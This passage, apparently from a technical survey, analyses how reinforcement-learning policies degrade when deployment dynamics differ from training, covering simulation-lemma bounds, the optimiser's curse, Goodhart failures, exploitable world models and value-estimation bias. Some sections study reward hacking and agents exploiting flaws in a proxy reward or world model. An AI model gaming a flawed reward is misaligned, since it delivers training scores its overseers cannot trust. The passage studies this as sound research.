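The simulation lemma uses only the largest change anywhere in the environment, even if the policy never leads there. Flooding the basement raises the chance that a basement search drains the battery from 50% to 100%, so δ is 0.5. With γ = 0.8 and rewards between 0 and 4, the tight bound allows the corridor policy's value to change by up to 13.3, but the value stays the same because the robot never goes to the basement under that policy.

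An average can replace the maximum. *MoMA* bounds the change in value using the total variation distance averaged over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in deployment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), which studies agents that train inside a learned model of their environment, instead averages over the pairs visited inside that model. When the basement floods, both averages are zero for the corridor policy, so both bounds correctly give no change in its value.

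Averaging does not distinguish the two cliff routes. At q = 0.01, the expected number of slips per episode is 0.106 on the edge route and 0.101 on the higher one, so a bound based on these figures is almost the same for both. But the edge route loses 11.25 and the higher one loses 0.20. A calculation has to include the values of the states where the agent might land to capture this difference, and the simulation lemma replaces all of those values with a single worst case.

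In Taxi, the actual loss is far below this worst case. With a limit of 200 steps, rewards between −10 and 20, and δ = 0.2 for rain, the undiscounted tight bound is 195 × 30 = 5,850, but the loss on the trip from Red to Green is at most about 5. The bound has to cover environments in which every departure from the expected path is permanent and loses as much reward as possible, whereas departures in Taxi are brief and lose little reward.

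The simulation lemma is therefore more useful as a guarantee than as a forecast. A small bound means the policy's value will change little in any environment that meets the lemma's conditions, but a large bound is weak evidence that the policy will fail. For a forecast, where the dynamics change matters more than how much they change. Engineers can partly investigate this before deployment, because the training value function already estimates the stakes, such as the −113 for stepping down from the edge.

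### Wasserstein distance and smooth values

Total variation distance measures how much probability moves but ignores how far it moves. Suppose a robot arm always stops 1 millimetre to the left of where the simulator predicts. The two positions never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the arm had stopped across the room. Bounds based on total variation are therefore useless for this kind of error.

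The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far the probability moves. If one distribution is a pile of earth to be reshaped into the other, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the earth must be carried. For the robot arm, it is 1 millimetre. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) make the same point in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, using an environment that moves the agent left or right by a fixed amount and a model that uses a slightly different amount. The Wasserstein distance between their predictions is the difference between the two amounts, while the total variation distance is 1 however small that difference is.

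To turn a short distance into a small change in value, one has to assume that nearby states have similar values. The usual assumption is that the value function is *Lipschitz*, meaning that for some constant L, the values of two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If W is the largest Wasserstein distance for any state and action, (P† − P)V is then at most LW in size, and the exact formula gives

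|J†(π) − J(π)| ≤ γ/(1−γ) · LW.

Qian and colleagues make this kind of assumption in their own bound on how an agent's rationality changes between training and deployment.

Near a cliff, a bound of this kind is either wrong or very loose. If a square's value includes the reward for entering it, an edge square and the cliff square below it differ in value by 101 to 110. They are one square apart, so L must be at least 110. A slip puts the agent two squares from where it was heading, so at q = 0.01 the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. With the expected number of moves above the cliff in place of γ/(1−γ), the bound is at least 23 for the edge route and 22 for the higher route. This is about twice the true loss for the edge route, but more than 100 times the true loss for the higher route.

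One constant L cannot describe both the squares near the cliff and the squares away from it. L = 1 fits the squares away from the cliff, where each step changes the value by about 1. With L = 1, the calculation gives 0.20 for the higher route, which is correct, but 0.21 for the edge route, which actually loses 11.25.

A smooth reward function would not be enough to fix this, because the dynamics can also separate nearby states. According to *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021), the best policy's Q values are Lipschitz if the rewards are Lipschitz and γK is below 1, where K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Asadi and colleagues prove their bound on the change in value under the same condition. In their small example grid, K is 2, because an obstacle can block an agent in one square while an agent in the next square moves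 on, so the condition fails for any γ of 0.5 or more. In Cliff Walking, K is at least 11, because a step down from the last edge square above the cliff sends the agent back to S, while a step down from the square to its right reaches G, eleven columns from S.

The problem is common in tasks with a goal. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that earns a reward r for reaching a goal in a continuous space. The agent's value is r where it can reach the goal in one step, but drops to at most γr just outside that region, where it needs another step. Random noise in the agent's movements turns this drop into a slope, but the slope is still steep if the noise is small compared with the length of a step. Distance on a map can also mislead because two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together but many steps apart.

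Gottesman and colleagues propose measuring smoothness only between points that are at least a chosen distance apart, which ignores small local jumps. In their test, an agent swims against a current towards a reward, and its value function has many such jumps, so the true Lipschitz constant is infinite. An exploration algorithm that takes the Lipschitz constant L as an input earned the most reward when they set L to about 1, close to the overall slope. This approach suits value functions with many small steps but helps less in Cliff Walking, where values differ by about 100 even between the cliff and the top row, three squares above it.

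## Why does stronger optimisation make the mismatch worse?

The simulation lemma holds for any policy, however engineers arrived at it, but training selects policies for high training value. That value can be high because the policy is good under both sets of dynamics, or because the policy happens to do better under the training dynamics than it would in deployment. Stronger optimisation raises the training value in both ways. In mild cases, this only makes the training value too optimistic, but in others further training lowers the deployment value.

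### Selection and the optimiser's curse

Each policy's training value is its deployment value plus a discrepancy, J(π) = J†(π) + D(π). Suppose that, across a large collection of policies, deployment values and discrepancies are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An engineer takes 100 policies from the collection and keeps the one with the highest training value. On average, this policy has a training value of 3.55 and a deployment value of 1.77. The average deployment value is half the average training value because J† and D vary by the same amount, so on average they contribute equally to a high total.

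| Policies compared | Winner's training value | Winner's deployment value | Best deployment value in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A longer search still helps here, because the winner's deployment value rises from row to row. But the gap between its training and deployment values grows from 1.09 to 2.72, and its regret relative to the best policy in the group grows from 0.45 to 1.13.

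Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimate for each option is right on average, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten options it is 1.54.

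Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

Clear differences between the options weaken the optimiser's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction attributes to a mistake in their simulation.

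Errors that all the options share also do less harm. If a simulator overstates the value of every policy by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. Changed dynamics often produce errors that are partly shared. On the cliff at a slip probability of 0.01, for example, a route along the top row loses 0.20, the same as the higher route one row below it.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior expectation using Bayes' rule. For the 100 policies above, this halves every training value. The forecast is then right on average, but the engineer still picks the same policy because halving all the values leaves their order unchanged. The choice changes only if the engineer knows that some training values are more reliable than others. Suppose one policy has a training value of 3.0 and a discrepancy variance of 1, while another has a training value of 2.5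 and a discrepancy variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 1.5 and 2.0, so the policy with the lower training value is the better choice. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know where to get these probability distributions.

### The same bias in simulators

Robotics engineers often don't know a robot's exact masses, friction or delays, so they train on several versions of a simulator with different settings. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the form that the optimiser's curse takes here, which they call *simulation optimisation bias*. For n randomly drawn simulators, it is

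E[highest average value that any policy achieves on the n simulators] − highest expected value that any policy achieves over all simulators.

The bias is never negative. The policy that is best over all simulators is always one of the candidates, and its expected average on the sample equals its true average. The highest average on the sample is at least as high as that policy's, so its expected value can't be below that policy's true average.

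Muratore and colleagues illustrate the problem with a passenger on a catapult who may be on Mars or Venus and wants to fly as low as possible. The passenger can only adjust the spring. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a spring setting of x gives a height of x² on Mars and (x − 2)² on Venus, and the two planets are equally likely. The best setting is 1, with an expected height of 1. If the passenger instead draws n planets at random and picks the best setting for that sample, the height in the sample is 1 − 1/n on average, while the expected height on the next flight is 1 + 1/n. With a single draw, the passenger expects a height of 0 and gets 2 on average. With ten draws, the figures are 0.9 and 1.1.

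Muratore and colleagues stop training once they estimate that the policy scores nearly as well on a set of sampled simulators as the best policy for that set. This guards against fitting too few simulators, but it relies on the real robot resembling a draw from the same distribution. If the robot's dynamics fall outside that distribution, sampling more simulators from it won't help.

### How deployment value can fall

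So far, a harder search has always improved the engineer's final policy, but in Cliff Walking it can make that policy worse. Suppose an agent in training finds a route along the top row, then the higher route, and finally the edge route. At q = 0.01, the values of these routes are as follows.

| Route | Training value | Deployment value | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −17 | −17.2 | 0.2 |
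| Higher route | −15 | −15.2 | 0.2 |
| Edge route | −13 | −24.25 | 11.25 |

The first improvement carries over to deployment in full. The next one gains two steps in training but loses about nine in deployment. The discrepancy depends heavily on the training value, because the best route in training is also the one where a slip does the most harm. This is likely to be common. A safety margin lowers the training value and brings no benefit if nothing ever goes wrong in training, so a good algorithm will remove it.

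A correlation between discrepancies and deployment values can therefore change the result of selection completely. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the case in which both are normal but correlated. If a is the variance of the deployment values, b the variance of the discrepancies and c their covariance, a very high training value m goes with an expected deployment value of about

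m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the multiplier is one half, as in the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi call that case "benign". Among the top scorers, training value becomes less and less informative about deployment value, but deployment value keeps rising. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive multiplier. Without that assumption, the multiplier can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, poor policies tend to have large discrepancies. Training values have the same spread as before and the best of 100 again scores 3.55, but its expected deployment value is −0.89, lower than that of a randomly picked policy.

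Stricter selection can lower the true value of the selected candidates even when discrepancies are independent of true value, if a few discrepancies are very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and discrepancies that follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates rises, then falls back to what it would be without selection. Past a certain point, only candidates with huge discrepancies are selected, and bad candidates are as likely to have them as good ones. By the paper's rough rule, selection should keep at least the top 14% of candidates even when the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.99.

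El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case in which the reward is right but one parameter of the dynamics is wrong. A recommender system shows a user 100 items in turn, each represented by a number. The user's current taste is a weighted average of a fixed preference and everything the system has shown so far. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the system adjusts by a step whose size the engineers choose. The engineers' simulator gives the fixed preference the weight of 50 past items, but real users give it the weight of only 5, so their tastes drift much more.

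Across 100,000 randomly chosen step sizes, scores in the simulator and with real users had a correlation of 0.8. A step size of 0.19 scored highest in the simulator, with 61,099, but scored 986 with real users. A step size of 0.31 would have scored 56,539 with real users. The example is somewhat extreme, because a single exact match between item and taste scores 100,000. A few near-exact matches could therefore account for most of the highest simulated score, and a small change in the dynamics can easily spoil such matches.

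### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which selecting for a measure can fail, and all of them can occur when dynamics change.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The best of 100 policies is an example.
- **Extremal.** Selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.
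- **Causal.** Acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. A navigation policy trained on recorded traffic may work for one car, but if thousands of cars use it, they change the traffic.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents with their own aims respond to the measure, like the people who alter their data once they know a prediction rule.

The cliff edge is a case of extremal failure. In one form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a "change in regime", the goal equals the measure plus one term below some threshold and plus a different term above it. The cliff routes fit this closely. Up to a training value of −15, deployment value is 0.2 lower than training value, and at −13 it is 11.25 lower. The other form, "model insufficiency", comes from a simplification that was accurate enough for the original data. An engineer might fit a simulator's air resistance to slow flights and then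 train a drone that learns to fly fast.

The choice of remedy depends on the kind of failure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional failure seems the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it, while extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. In the cliff grid, for example, an engineer with data from only the top two rows could not work out how much to subtract from the value of the edge route, however much data they had.

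*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law, since the original law does not seem to be about it. The objection has some force. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, but in the example with 100 policies, the relationship between training and deployment values stays the same after selection, and anyone who knows it can predict the shortfall.

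### Wrong rewards under fixed dynamics

Stronger optimisation can also make a policy worse when the dynamics stay fixed and the reward is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to language models trained against a learned reward. Karwowski and colleagues then measured how often stronger optimisation lowers the true return in a wide range of small environments.

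The experiments used plain grids, a slippery version of Cliff Walking, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. The researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten imperfect rewards, or *proxies*. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength, from a policy that acts almost at random to the best possible policy for the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. This shows that such falls are neither rare nor inevitable, but the percentage depends on how the rewards were generated and is not an estimate for real tasks.

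Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted numbers of visits to each state-action pair. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of its visits multiplied by the reward, so each reward function sets the direction in which return increases fastest.

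Training on the proxy starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action has dropped to zero, it has to turn and continue along the face, which may lead away from the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and its angle to the proxy's direction grows every time. The true return therefore becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

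The same picture suggests when to stop training. If engineers know that the true reward lies within a certain angle of the proxy, they can stop just before the next step could reduce the return for some reward within that angle. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in return, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

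The weak point of this approach is the angle between the rewards, which depends on all states and actions, including those that ordinary behaviour never reaches. In the best-known examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy is accurate for ordinary behaviour and fails completely elsewhere. The number of dead snakes handed in, for example, is a reasonable measure of pest control until a bounty leads people to farm snakes. Anyone who estimated the angle from ordinary behaviour would think it small and stop optimising too late. Allowing for every possibility might mean stopping almost at once. It is also unclear how well the picture describes the training of large neural networks, which need not take the steepest path through the space of visits.

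A similar objection applies to the study of changed dynamics, because regret is at most twice the largest change in any policy's value between training and deployment, however strong the search. Large losses therefore require policies whose values differ greatly between training and deployment, and a search strong enough to find them.

### Why imperfect models are exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues first released in May 2026, deals directly with changed dynamics. An agent can plan or train inside a *world model*, which is a model of the environment. They call a world model *exploitable* if there is a value inversion between it and the real environment.

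Two further definitions exclude uninteresting cases. Dynamics are *trivial* if every policy has the same value under them. Two sets of dynamics are *equivalent* if they rank all policies identically, including ties. The can-collecting robot provides an example of equivalence. With the ageing battery, any policy that chooses among the corridor, the basement and the lobby with fixed probabilities has a deployment value of

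J† = J/(0.5 + 0.1J).

This increases with J, so all such policies rank in the same order as in training, even though most of their values have dropped.

The main theorem is that any two sets of dynamics that are neither trivial nor equivalent have a value inversion on every policy set that contains an open subset. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. This condition holds for the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone, the set of policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of almost deterministic policies. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't rule out inversions.

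The proof follows the effect of small changes to a policy. Suppose the robot searches the corridor with probability p and otherwise waits. In training, its value is 5(1 + 2p)/(1 + p), which rises from 5 at p = 0 to 7.5 at p = 1. In deployment, with the very old battery, its value is (1 + 2p)/(0.2 + 0.6p), which falls from 5 to 3.75 over the same range. Any increase in p therefore raises the training value and lowers the deployment value. For example, moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 raises the training value from 6.67 to 6.88 and lowers the deployment value from 4.00 to 3.93, so these two policies form an inverted pair.

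Most policies have many action probabilities that can change at once. The *gradient* of a value is the combination of small changes that raises it fastest. If the gradients of J and J† point in different directions at some policy, some change raises J and lowers J†. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite one give an inverted pair. To rule out such pairs, the gradients must point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the two sets of dynamics are then equivalent, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies.

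The geometric argument for wrong rewards relies on fixed dynamics, under which each policy corresponds to one point in the space of visits and both returns are linear in that space. It does not carry over directly when the dynamics change, because the same policy then has one set of visits in training and another in deployment. Deployment value can therefore start to fall before training reaches any face of the solid, as it does for the robot that searches more often.

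### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that an inversion exists, but it may be tiny and may not involve the policy that training produces. For example, suppose a basement search drains the ageing battery 60% of the time instead of 62.5%, so that the dynamics are no longer equivalent to those in training. The corridor, basement and waiting policies are then worth 6, 5.88 and 5 in deployment, which is the same order as before. Now compare the basement policy with one that searches the corridor 55% of the time and otherwise waits.

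| Policy | Training value | Deployment value |
|---|---|---|
| Always search the basement | 6.67 | 5.88 |
| Corridor 55%, wait 45% | 6.77 | 5.75 |
| Always search the corridor | 7.50 | 6.00 |

The first two policies form an inverted pair, but the differences are only about 0.1. Training that runs to completion selects the corridor policy, which is best in both settings, so it has no regret. More optimisation helps here, because an agent that stopped at the mixed policy would do worse in deployment.

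A finite list of policies may have no inversion, as with the robot's three simple policies in this example. For wrong rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, apart from some degenerate cases, any finite list of policies and any reward allow a second reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first and reverses no pair of policies. They proved this by gradually changing the first reward into its opposite and stopping when two policies first tied.

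Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that this result has no counterpart for dynamics. Their counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, another never does, and the third earns a reward in only one of the states. The three policies rank in the same order under every possible set of dynamics, so any two sets of dynamics are equivalent. They leave open whether a simple condition identifies which finite lists of policies are safe.

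They also connect exploitation to *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well on a flawed reward and badly on the intended one. For any inverted pair, they construct a second reward that reverses the ranking of the two policies without changing the training dynamics. The new reward for each state and action is the discounted number of visits by the policy that is better in deployment, minus the discounted number by the other policy. For the robot with the very old battery, this reward is 5 for each step of waiting and −2.5 for each corridor search and each step with a flat battery. In the simulator, waiting is then worth 25 and searching the corridor is worth −12.5.

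In this sense, an engineer could describe any single inversion as an error in the reward. But the construction requires knowing the inverted pair in advance, so it can't help anyone find one.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since some inversion is almost unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when large ones are impossible. They count an inversion as larger than ε only if the two policies differ by more than ε in training and by more than ε, the other way round, in deployment. For rewards between 0 and 1, and dynamics that differ by a total variation distance of at most δ, no inversion larger than ε exists if the effective horizon is at most

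H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The *safe horizon*, H, follows from the tight simulation lemma. If each policy's value can shift by at most B, the two differences in an inversion add up to at most 2B, so they cannot both exceed B. H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

With model errors of at most δ = 0.01 and a tolerated inversion of ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The tolerated inversion equals the maximum reward for one step, while the largest possible value is 11. For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so a safe horizon of 100 requires model errors no larger than about 0.0001.

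The safe horizon, like the simulation lemma, is based on the worst case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared it with the true figures for three-state environments with γ = 0.9. The larger change in dynamics again had the smaller effect. The largest inversion was 0.66 for a pair of dynamics with δ = 0.81 and 4.35 for a pair with δ = 0.64. The formula's upper limits were 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

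The safe horizon also doesn't limit regret to ε. The two levers from the earlier example tie in training, so they don't form an inversion of any size, but an agent that settles on the left one has a regret of 1.65. The safe horizon does rule out cases where a policy has a clear advantage in training but is clearly worse in deployment.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues credit *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) with the first formal account of the idea that a poor model calls for a shorter planning horizon. When an agent estimates the dynamics from little data, it can get a better policy by planning with a lower discount factor than the task's own.

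The optimiser's curse helps to explain why stronger optimisation makes the mismatch worse. With a discount factor of 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and errors in the estimated dynamics cannot affect its choice. As the discount factor rises, the choice depends more on predictions about later states, and more policies could rank first because an error inflates their estimated value. Lowering the discount factor shortens the agent's horizon, which has a similar effect to comparing 10 policies instead of 10,000. But a shorter horizon also makes the agent ignore real later consequences, so the best horizon depends on how much data there is.

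This argument is about random estimation errors, and it may not hold when the dynamics have changed systematically. In the robot's simulator, the corridor policy is best at γ = 0.8, and shortening the horizon further would not make the robot wait, because waiting earns the least immediate reward. But at γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 10 in the simulator and searching the corridor is worth 9.2. A flat battery reduces value more when the robot plans further ahead, so the robot would learn to wait, which is also the best policy with the very old battery.

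## How do errors in a learned value function combine with changed dynamics?

In most of the examples so far, training produced exact values, and the whole loss came from the change in dynamics. In a large environment, an agent usually has to estimate its values with a neural network, and some of the estimates are wrong. Its deployment regret can then come from approximation error, the changed dynamics, or both. The simplest bounds add the two, which is correct as a worst case but often describes the actual regret poorly, because changed dynamics can take the agent to states where its values are much less accurate, and sometimes one error cancels the other.

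### The cost of wrong values under fixed dynamics

Let Q* be the true Q values of the best policy for the training dynamics, and let Q̂ be the values the agent has learned. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every state and action. The agent acts *greedily*, which means that it always takes the action with the highest learned value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that this costs at most

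2ε/(1−γ)

compared with the best policy.

To prove this, suppose a is the best action in some state, but the agent takes b because b's learned value is at least as high. The true value of b is at most ε below its learned value, and the true value of a is at most ε above its learned value, so b is worse than a by at most 2ε. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

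The can-collecting robot's loss can reach this limit. With a charged battery, the exact training values are 7.5 for the corridor, 7 for the basement and 7 for waiting. If the learned value of the corridor is just over 0.25 too low and that of waiting is just over 0.25 too high, the robot waits forever. It loses 0.5 per step, and the discount weights sum to 5, so the total loss is 2.5, which equals 2 × 0.25/0.2. If the errors lead the robot to choose the basement instead, each search still loses 0.5, but the battery soon runs flat and the total loss is only 0.83.

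Singh and Yee asked whether small errors in a value function could lead to arbitrarily bad performance, and the bound rules this out. However, the bound is weak for long horizons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a 1% error in state values that leads to a loss of up to 198%, which corresponds to γ = 0.99. If both percentages refer to the largest possible value, the bound allows a loss greater than any policy could have.

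A small loss can also be misleading. Singh and Yee note that if the only aim is to reach a goal, heavy discounting can make success and failure look almost the same. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 that is twenty steps away is worth about 0.01, so an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.01 in discounted value.

### Adding the change in dynamics

Let Q† be the true Q values of the best policy for the deployment dynamics, and suppose they differ from Q* by at most Δ. The learned values are then within ε + Δ of Q†, and the same proof, applied in deployment, gives

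deployment regret ≤ 2(ε + Δ)/(1−γ).

Qian and colleagues obtain a sum of the same kind for episodes of H steps. Their bound has separate terms for changes in the starting states and in the transitions, and an approximation error of ε adds another 2Hε.

The simulation lemma limits Δ, and *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves a similar limit directly for Q values. But using that limit here makes the regret bound looser than necessary by a factor of the horizon. Take γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1, and dynamics that differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.01. The tight simulation lemma gives Δ ≤ 0.83, so the regret bound is about 18.5, although no policy's return can exceed 10. The bound is this loose because Δ already includes errors from the whole horizon, and the bound counts Δ again at every step.

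A better bound comes from comparing whole policies, as in the earlier derivation of the 2B limit on regret. The learned policy is no longer the best in training, but it is within 2ε/(1−γ) of the best, so its regret is at most

2B + 2ε/(1−γ).

With the same numbers, this is 1.65 + 2 = 3.65. The two losses still add, but the total is less than a fifth of the first bound.

The bound with Δ also includes changes that don't affect the agent's choice. With the very old battery, the best achievable values are 4 for the corridor, 4 for the basement and 5 for waiting. They have fallen by 3.5, 3 and 2, so Δ = 3.5. Even with ε = 0, the bound is 35, while the true regret is 1.25. Much of the fall is common to all three actions and doesn't change their order. The robot chooses the wrong action because the corridor's lead over waiting has changed from +0.5 to −1.

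### Coverage

Both bounds use the largest approximation error in any state, as if the agent met it at every step. Learned values tend to be accurate in states that came up often in training and inaccurate elsewhere. A change in dynamics can alter how often the agent visits states where the values are inaccurate.

Suppose the learned values are wrong by 0.1 in common states and by 10 in rare ones. In training, 1% of the agent's visits are to rare states, so the average error is

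0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2.

In deployment, the changed dynamics raise the share of rare states to 30%, and the average becomes

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.07.

The learned values are the same in both settings, but the average error is 15 times larger under the changed dynamics. A greedy agent loses at most twice the error at each step, so with γ = 0.9 the limit on its total loss rises from 4 to 61, before counting any change in the true values. The worst-case bound is 200 in both settings because it uses ε = 10 for each.

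The learned value function had large errors in rare states. These errors would have remained almost harmless if the changed dynamics had not made the policy visit those states more often. The extra visits added approximation error only because the values there were inexact.

A common measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient*, C. For changed dynamics, we compare how often the policy visits each state-action pair in deployment with how often that pair appeared in training. C is the largest of these ratios. If each rare state becomes 30 times as common, C is 30. By a result from Jiang and Xie, the average error in deployment is at most C times the average error in training. In the example, this limit is 6, about twice the actual average of 3.07. If the policy reaches even one state in deployment that never appeared in training, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. On the cliff,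 this happens when an agent that trained only on the higher route can slip onto the edge row.

Jiang and Xie also prove an identity that puts both kinds of error into one formula. Let f be a learned Q function for a policy π. Its *Bellman error* at a state and action is f minus the reward and the discounted value of f one step later. The identity states that f overestimates the policy's value by the average Bellman error over the policy's visits, divided by 1−γ. Applying it to the deployment dynamics P† and separating out the training dynamics P gives

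predicted value − J†(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[(f − r − γPf) + γ(P − P†)f],

where E averages over the policy's visits in deployment. The first bracket is the learning error and the second term is the effect of the changed dynamics. If f is exact for the training dynamics, the first bracket is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one for the change in value. Both terms can be positive or negative, so they can reinforce or offset each other. The learning error also counts according to deployment visits, so a low average error on training data is reassuring only if the two sets of visits are similar.

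### Maximisation bias

Q-learning tends to overestimate values, an effect called *maximisation bias*. Its update target includes the highest Q value in the next state, so the optimiser's curse applies to single actions as well as to whole policies.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size for n actions with equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, the highest estimate is too high by

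ε(n−1)/(n+1).

The bias is 0.6ε for the four actions in Cliff Walking and 0.71ε for the six in Taxi. It is smaller if one action is clearly better than the rest, so Thrun and Schwartz expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

The overestimate then enters the targets for earlier states and spreads backwards. Thrun and Schwartz studied tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Neighbouring states on the way there differ in value only through discounting, so a small bias can put them in the wrong order. With five actions and a path of 60 steps, they expect Q-learning to fail if ε is above 0.0094. In their simulated robot task, the best of six function approximators failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 or more. One of the others often produced values too high by 10 or more, although the largest final reward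 was 1.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two tables of Q values. To update one table, it picks the best next action using that table and takes the action's value from the other. If the errors in the two tables are independent, an action overestimated in one is no more likely than any other action to be overestimated in the second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports a test in which Q-learning's overestimates grew with the number of actions while double Q-learning was unbiased.

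Double DQN adapts double Q-learning to neural networks. It replaces the second table with an older copy of the same network, so the two sets of errors are far from independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. When they trained two sets of values, each using the other's estimates, overestimation fell in 42 games and performance improved in 47.

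Reducing bias further did not always help. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two fully separate networks, overestimation fell and often became underestimation, but the overall score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers.

Removing all the bias would only make the values correct for the training dynamics, and on the cliff those values still favour the edge route. The bias also interacts with changed dynamics, because an agent corrects its overestimates during training by trying the actions it overrates and finding them worse than expected. The overestimates that remain after training are therefore likely to be for states and actions it seldom tried, and changed dynamics may lead it to those.

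### Offline learning: poor coverage without changed dynamics

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of past medical treatments, without trying actions itself. Even if the dynamics are the same in the records and in deployment, the learned policy differs from the one that produced the records, so it can lead to states and actions that the records barely cover. A neural network still estimates values for these, and the resulting mistakes are called *extrapolation error*. A greedy agent favors actions whose values are overestimated, and it gets no new experience to correct those estimates.

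In an invented example, one action has been tried thousands of times and is worth 1. Ten others are worth 0, but they have been tried so few times that their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a worthless one 82% of the time.

The usual response is *pessimism*, which means ranking actions by a cautious lower estimate of their value. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each uncertain estimate, the chance of a worthless choice falls to about 1%. Jiang and Xie explain the benefit in terms of coverage. A pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the records cover well. Without pessimism, their guarantee requires records that cover both the best policy and the policy the agent ends up with, and nobody can know which policy the agent will end up with when collecting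 the data.

Extrapolation is harder to avoid when several agents act together. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions in every state, and the records contain few of them. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, update values by changing only some agents' actions and keeping the recorded actions for the rest. They prove that the mismatch with the data grows only in proportion to the number of agents changed, if the agents acted independently when the data were collected. In a navigation task with records of random behaviour, changing one agent at a time scored 77.7, against 62.2 for a method that changes all of them together. With records of coordinated experts, it scored 97.2 against 112, so staying close to the data can also lower the score.

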